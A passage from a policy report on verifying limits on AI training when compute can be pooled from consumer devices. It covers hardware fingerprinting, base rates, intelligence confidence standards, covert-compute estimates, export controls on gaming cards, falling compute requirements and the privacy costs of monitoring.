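One of the engineers might also know the answer. A record of how many tokens the pool processes per second would replace most of the calculation. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will fill the information gathered by technical means with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. That seems particularly likely here, because satellites and power meters cannot measure the least certain factor.

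Analysts can sometimes tell from a finished model what hardware its developers used. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that the research group Unemployment Labs examined the published parameters of Chinese models in November 2026. Developers start training from random numbers, and the chip that generates them leaves a faint pattern that partly survives training. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It also linked six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need American approval for export to China. The group estimated that five training runs had used about 12,000 of these chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000.

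The method would help less with pooled phones. It identifies the chip that generated the starting numbers, which may not be the chip that trained the model. If an operator generated the starting numbers on one ordinary graphics card and sent them to a million phones, the model would carry the card's pattern. The analysts would also need a copy of the model, which the operator of a secret project has no reason to publish.

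Estimates of efficiency can in turn help analysts judge what the phones were for. If the trial cluster suggests that a training run would take 50 years, the operator probably didn't collect them for training, unless they misjudged the hardware or expect better software.

### Why most suspicious cases would be innocent

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a country contains 1,000 suspicious collections of devices, and that one of them is a real training project. A test flags 90 per cent of real projects and, by mistake, 5 per cent of innocent collections. On average, the results would be:

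| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real project | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Innocent collections | about 50 | about 949 | 999 |

The test flags about 51 cases, of which 0.9 are real. The chance that a flagged case is real is 0.9 ÷ 50.85, or slightly less than 2 per cent. People often overlook the base rate, the share of real projects among all the cases tested, and assume that if a test catches 90 per cent of violations, a flagged case is 90 per cent likely to be a violation.

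The base rate of one in 1,000 is a guess. If ten of the 1,000 collections were real, a flagged case would be real about 15 per cent of the time. But even one in 1,000 may be too high. Police and journalists have reported finding phone farms, SIM farms and a warehouse of consoles running a football game, and no pool of phones training a large model, although secret projects would be missing from these reports.

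More evidence can overcome a low base rate. In this example a flag is 18 times as likely for a real project as for an innocent one (90 ÷ 5), so it multiplies the odds by 18. A flag from a different test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 2 per cent to about 24 per cent, and a flag from a third would raise it to about 85 per cent.

Combining tests works only if they can fail separately. High electricity use and waste heat, for example, are nearly the same observation, so a site that passes one test will usually pass the other, whatever its machines are doing. A bank record and a copy of the software are much closer to independent. In 2002, the price and precision of Iraq's aluminium tubes, and its secrecy about them, looked like separate reasons to suspect centrifuges, but a rocket programme under sanctions could explain all three.

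The case of the Chinese models is a better example of independent evidence. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had already cited American intelligence that the Chinese company Moonshot used banned chips. Unemployment Labs then reached a similar conclusion from the models themselves. Neither source settles whether anyone broke the law, because Moonshot could have used chips in a data centre abroad.

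The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 2 per cent chance could justify a closer look at some records, but not a public accusation. The draft agreement allows 20 challenge inspections per country each year. Visiting all 51 flagged sites would take about two and a half years, so inspectors would have to use other evidence to choose among them.

### Likelihood and confidence

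US intelligence agencies have a common vocabulary for uncertain judgements. Congress called for stronger analytic standards in 2004, after the failures over Iraq, and the current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015. It gives each term for likelihood a numerical range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
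| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. High confidence generally requires good information from several sources, while low confidence means that the information is scarce, doubtful or hard to piece together. For example, someone who has tested a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that heads has a 50 per cent chance, but someone who says 50 per cent because they know nothing about the question should have low confidence. Under the directive, analysts are not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

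An analyst could write that the million phones are unlikely to complete a forbidden run within a year, since the calculation gave a probability of about 40 per cent. The analyst should then state in a separate sentence that confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody has trained a large language model on pooled phones. Without that sentence, a reader might see "unlikely" and stop worrying, when knowing about the low confidence might have led them to pay for a trial cluster.

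The flagged building's 2 per cent probability falls under "almost no chance". Analysts could have moderate or high confidence in that estimate if the agency had tried the test on hundreds of known sites, but their confidence would be low if the error rates were guesses.

The directive also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and to consider alternative explanations. Both rules address what went wrong in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. It printed the dissenting views, but expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear and other weapons programmes. Readers who relied on this summary could easily miss how much the nuclear judgement depended on a disputed explanation of the tubes.

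Public statements are often much vaguer than the standards require written analysis to be. In November 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that China appeared to have had access to advanced AI chips. Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* reports that Clayton based this on an indictment and did not specify the chip models, quantities or recipients. Other governments could not use such a statement to judge whether someone had exceeded a limit measured in FLOP.

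### Published estimates of whether a secret project would be caught

Research on chip smuggling gives some idea of how well outsiders can estimate the amount of hidden hardware. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's later estimate, which covers the period to the end of 2025, also has a wide range.

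Researchers can document only part of the trade. In *Covert Compute*, written for the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese government records, trade data and company records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Kondi found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in purchases by Chinese research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of chips that had travelled through Southeast Asia and India over four years. The analysis counted only chips that the records named, so the real amounts could be much higher. Kondi also traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. These methods, like the other searches of sales records, would work poorly for phones.

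Analysts can estimate hidden computing from chip counts or from the demand for computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that China could have obtained by every route, and a companion article works backwards from the computing that Chinese models need. The second method would in principle include consumer devices, since a model takes the same number of operations on any hardware. But it could reveal only a large discrepancy, and 10^24 FLOP would be smaller than the rounding error.

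The most detailed public estimate of secret AI projects comes from *Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to describe the future it wants. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would use sales records and the visibility of large data centres to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

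The scenario's supplement on covert projects explains this figure. It assumes that China runs a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, of the roughly 200 million the scenario expects to exist at the start of 2029.

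These percentages describe how much hardware could go missing, not the chance that a project would escape notice. The estimate excludes anything investigators find after the diversion. A co-author wrote in an online discussion that investigators would very likely find a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents by 2040, though the team was less sure without future tools such as reliable lie detectors. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

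*Plan A* counts AI hardware. In their summary, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, which would make little sense if the total included the world's phones and gaming cards. Baker and colleagues' framework requires states to check for large, decentralised collections of hidden chips, but it also covers AI hardware, in this case thousands of high-end chips running for months. They list open research problems for technical monitoring but none for intelligence work, partly because their research is unclassified. Neither source gives a probability of finding a pool of consumer devices.

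*Plan A* reasonably leaves out consumer devices. A secret project with 1.5 million H100s running at half their peak speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in 22 minutes. Even the low end of the estimate, 200,000 H100-equivalents, would need less than three hours. Matching those 200,000 would take about 139 million phones under the best assumptions used above. A government that could hide so many AI chips would have little use for phones, and phones would add little risk to a plan that can already tolerate such a project.

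An estimate that 98.5 per cent of AI chips are traceable covers neither phones nor gaming cards. This omission matters much more under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues because its limits are so low. A million phones could exceed its training limit in 16 days if everything went well, and a few hundred gaming cards could do so in a year.

*Plan A* may face the same problem later. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. A commenter there says the plan also foresees restrictions if consumer demand for computing grows rapidly. The commenter expected such growth to be obvious in economic data, which would give governments some warning but would not show who was pooling the devices.

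## Whether to exempt, watch or control consumer hardware

An agreement that limits AI training could exempt consumer devices, require monitoring of people who collect or pool them, or restrict the devices and the research that makes them useful for training. The best choice depends partly on whether the agreement is meant to keep AI below a fixed level or only to supervise the most advanced projects.

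### The case for an exemption

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant security processor to AI chips so that a chip's owner can prove to other countries what the chip has been used for. They conclude that consumer cards could probably be exempted from needing the processor, although they accept that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful than its AI chips and may be better value.

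Their main reason is scale. They think nobody is ever likely to train a model that is very powerful for its time on a large number of home computers. They also doubt that enough gaming cards exist for a stockpile to matter, and a buyer who wanted a large share of them would stand out. They expect states and big companies to avoid consumer chips in good faith, but the reason they give is that inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably catch anyone who tried to use them, which sounds more like deterrence.

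Smaller groups could still buy enough cards to fine-tune or run a model. Aarne and Petrie think these groups would pose little danger as long as secure chips kept them from copying the most powerful models. If small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, restricting new sales would hardly help, because governments could not recall the cards people already owned.

The exemption would apply only if governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. They also suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software or have fast network connections, which would encourage manufacturers to make more restricted products, like today's game consoles.

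Random checks would be more likely to detect large stockpiles than small ones. If inspectors traced one card in every 1,000, they would check about 40,000 a year and have a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one card from a stockpile of 600, or an 18 per cent chance for a stockpile of 200. To detect the stockpile, they would also have to notice that the card's paperwork was false.

Limiting what a card can do is also difficult. In 2021 Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 to halve its speed when it detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners could bypass it completely. A government's engineers could presumably bypass a limit on AI training too.

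The case for exemption is strongest if an agreement only has to supervise the most advanced AI, which is what Aarne and Petrie have in mind. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead sets a fixed limit, which a few hundred gaming cards could exceed in a year, even though all the world's gaming cards together could not match the largest data centres. Secure chips also can't protect models that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using those, so they limit only how much further anyone may train them.

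### Watching large purchases and pools

The draft requires countries to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips below its hardware limit. Owners may keep small sets of chips without supervision, but may not network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. The draft's notes apply this monitoring duty to sales above one H100-equivalent, but do not require sellers to register every such chip.

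The draft's threshold is based on the chips' combined TPP, the measure used in US export controls. By this measure, three RTX 5090s or about 100 iPhone 17 Pros exceed one H100-equivalent. A family buying a gaming computer would attract no attention, but a small animation studio or a company replacing its employees' phones might. Someone could stay below the threshold by buying two cards at a time from different shops, but would need 300 purchases to collect 600 cards.

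Scher and colleagues think this light approach is enough because few powerful chips would be unaccounted for once countries had registered all large clusters. That is plausible for H100s, which are mostly in data centres, but it is not true of gaming cards, most of which have never been part of a cluster.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers measures governments could add if developers became better at training across many small clusters. They could cap the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, lower the limit on its speed, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or rely on intelligence agencies. Barnett warns that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive and that competent adversaries might disguise their traffic.

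A memory cap would affect consumer devices more than AI chips, because consumer devices have more memory relative to their speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total. It would take 41 RTX 5090s to exceed a cap at that level, about half as many as it would take to exceed the limit based on 16-bit peak speed. It would take 107 iPhones, a number many offices have. Applying the cap only to devices that work together would exempt those offices, but inspectors would then need to know what the devices were doing.

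Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing in large data centres instead. This would keep AI chips in fewer places, but some of those buyers might turn to gaming cards, as Chinese companies did when they could not get AI chips.

### Controlling exports and research

The draft is stricter about sales to countries outside the agreement. Members could sell them advanced chips that are not AI chips only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. "Advanced" means made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers introduced 28-nanometre technology around 2011, so the category includes the main chips in nearly every recent phone, laptop and console. Members could sell these chips to each other without restriction.

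Such a rule would make it harder for an outsider to replace AI chips with consumer ones, and would give countries a reason to join. One precedent is CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western countries restricted exports, including semiconductors, to the Communist bloc. But if outsiders bought even a tenth of the world's new phones, the technical body would have to track 120 million a year, as well as used phones and phones that travellers carry. The rule would also do nothing about a member that secretly pooled its own citizens' devices.

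Negotiators would have to settle what the rule covers. The draft defines advanced chips as integrated circuits but does not say whether a finished phone counts. A phone chip with a neural processor might also fall under the draft's broad definition of AI chips, in which case members would normally refuse to sell it to outsiders.

The proposed limits on research would also apply inside member countries. They cover methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI, and distributed training that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues say officials might add research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently if it threatened verification. Officials would monitor some of the restricted research and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers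 and track where they work and live.

The drafters say they are not enthusiastic about restricting research and hope to keep the restrictions narrow. They consider enforcement feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general-purpose AI. Improving training on consumer devices may require less specialised skills. For example, Chen connected an iPhone to an old desktop computer, and Kumaresan trained a model on Apple's Neural Engine, and each published as a sole author.

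Much of this research also has harmless uses. The repair Geyko and colleagues made to Apple's software helps an app adapt a model to the device's owner without sending private data to a company. Many of the methods a ban would target are already public, including DiLoCo and the compression used for Covenant-72B.

American law offers precedents, though not very reassuring ones. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

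Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. Those rules did not stop the encryption program PGP from spreading around the world after 1991. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Barnett raises the newer problem that limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

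### The American line on gaming cards

The United States has tried to control the most powerful gaming cards but not the rest. Its first rule on AI chips, from October 2022, applied only to chips that were fast and had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap.

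According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials probably wanted to lower the performance limit for data-centre chips from a TPP of 4,800 to 1,600 without catching gaming cards. Products not designed or marketed for data centres therefore need a licence only from 4,800 up, and the procedure is lighter.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, was above the threshold. An exporter shipping one to China had to apply at least 25 days in advance. CSET notes that an exporter could send the card to a Vietnam-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu without a licence.

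In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,700. The limit on each card hardly restricted what a buyer could assemble, because it takes 54 RTX 4090Ds instead of 48 RTX 4090s to reach 16 H100-equivalents by the draft agreement's measure.

Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090D had a TPP of about 4,750, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new American restrictions had stopped its sale. Nvidia then prepared a second version with a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth, according to leaked specifications in DLCompare's *Nvidia’s upcoming ‘Double D’ GPU is now the ‘5090D V2,’ leak reveals*. That put the bandwidth at 1,344 GB/s, just under a reported new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

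China then stopped granting import permits for the card on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cites the Financial Times. Chinese AI developers had been using the card in place of AI chips they could not get. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times called the ban the end of a "back channel" to Nvidia's latest technology, and other commentators pointed out that it also hurt hobbyists who run AI models at home.

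American policy on AI chips had meanwhile loosened. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that made it easier to get a licence to export the H200 to China if an independent American laboratory tests the chips first. The H200 has more than twice the TPP of an RTX 5090. The rule changed how officials review applications for such chips, and the 4,800 limit for gaming cards still appears to apply in late 2026.

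These rules show that a government can write a definition that separates powerful gaming cards from ordinary ones. But they were designed to keep hardware from particular countries, and barely address how many cards one person may collect. They were also hard to follow. In public comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one commenter wrote that the 2022 version affected tens of millions of separate items, and another that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations. Every electronics shop would have to be able to understand rules for consumer devices.

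### When training needs less computing

The draft's limits would have to fall as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the technical body would have to lower the hardware limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.16 over 4.2 years, and a single RTX 5090 would then exceed it.

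The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for up to thirty days in an emergency. Devices that millions of people already own could then require monitoring. Barnett expects limits on computing to become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the computing needed to train a given model also falls threefold each year, the cost of training it would fall a hundredfold in 3.4 years. Many of the devices people buy today will still be in use then, so controls on sales would have to begin years before the devices became dangerous.

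Newer estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given AI capability vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a 1.6-fold improvement with training data and model size held constant. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it combines the results. It forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

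| Fall in computing needed per year | Where the figure comes from | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Same data and model size | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | Draft agreement | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for 2026 | 18 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate for 2023–2025 | 13 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how quickly later developers catch up with an existing model when they can use better data, including text written by stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of its abilities with about 3 per cent of the computing. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data. The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to consumer hardware, because a small project could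 learn from published models, though learning from them may not take it much beyond their abilities.

Some evidence also suggests that small projects benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, as summarised by Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

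If future improvements follow the same pattern, a ban on large runs would slow the fall in requirements. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from small experiments to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training computing.

Aarne and Petrie argue that new methods that reduce computing requirements also help people with large computers, who would therefore probably still have the strongest models and could use them to defend against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement has to govern only the most powerful models of the day, and what consumer hardware can do matters less.

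This answer doesn't work for the draft agreement, which stops everyone from training larger models. The frontier would stand still, and consumer hardware would catch up. Scher and colleagues also doubt that stronger AI could defend against every threat. They suggest that biological weapons may be much easier to use than to defend against. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to worry about models trained on gaming cards, even if data centres can train far better ones.

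### What monitoring would reveal about ordinary people

Most published work on verification is about what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis. These problems are much larger for consumer devices than for data centres, because nearly everyone a government would monitor is doing nothing wrong.

| Source of information | What it could show about a pool | What it would show about other people | Legal limit or precedent |
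|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Large or repeated purchases | Names, addresses, spending | Logs of cold-medicine buyers in the US |
| Platform reports | One demanding app on many devices | Which apps people use, and when | EU consent rules for reading data on devices |
| Network data | Regular heavy traffic between homes | Whom people contact, when they are at home | EU rulings against blanket data retention |
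| Device inspection | The training software itself | Messages, photos, health and location | Warrants for phone searches in the US |

Sales records are the least intrusive of these measures. American pharmacies must check the identity of people who buy cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, and log each sale. In the European Union, sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals used in explosives within 24 hours. A similar rule for gaming cards could apply only to people who buy five or more, which would exempt nearly all gamers. It would not record devices people already own.

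Platform companies could report totals instead of names. If Apple or Google noticed that one app was using a million phones heavily every night, it could examine the app without telling a government who had installed it. EU law generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless the information is needed for a service the person requested. Companies can also hinder pooling without collecting any data, as Apple does by stopping iPhone apps from using the graphics processor in the background.

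Even when encryption hides what people send, the timing and destination of their network traffic can show when they are at home and whom they contact. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law on retaining such data, and in 2016 it again ruled against blanket retention. It has since allowed temporary retention when a country faces a serious threat to national security, and a government might argue that dangerous AI is such a threat.

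In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. How far the ruling protects other network data is unsettled. False alarms would be a problem even where the law allowed a search. In a country of 100 million households, a program that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would make suspects of 100,000 households.

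Homes have strong protection against physical searches as well. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under lamps. Commercial buildings have less protection, so devices gathered in one would be easier to investigate lawfully than devices spread across homes. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant if an owner refuses to admit inspectors, and courts would probably require at least that before foreign inspectors could enter someone's home.

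Inspecting devices would give the best evidence but also reveal the most about their owners. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, American police have generally needed a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. If software searched every phone automatically, officers would not need to see private data, but this raises other objections.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would alert Apple only after about 30 matches. Security researchers warned that governments could demand that Apple search for other material. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

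A program that looked for AI training on phones would not need to examine photos or messages, but it would have to distinguish a forbidden project from the training that Google's keyboard already does. A government could later make the program look for banned messaging apps too. It would be least useful against a state that pooled its own citizens' phones, since that state could order phone makers to turn it off.
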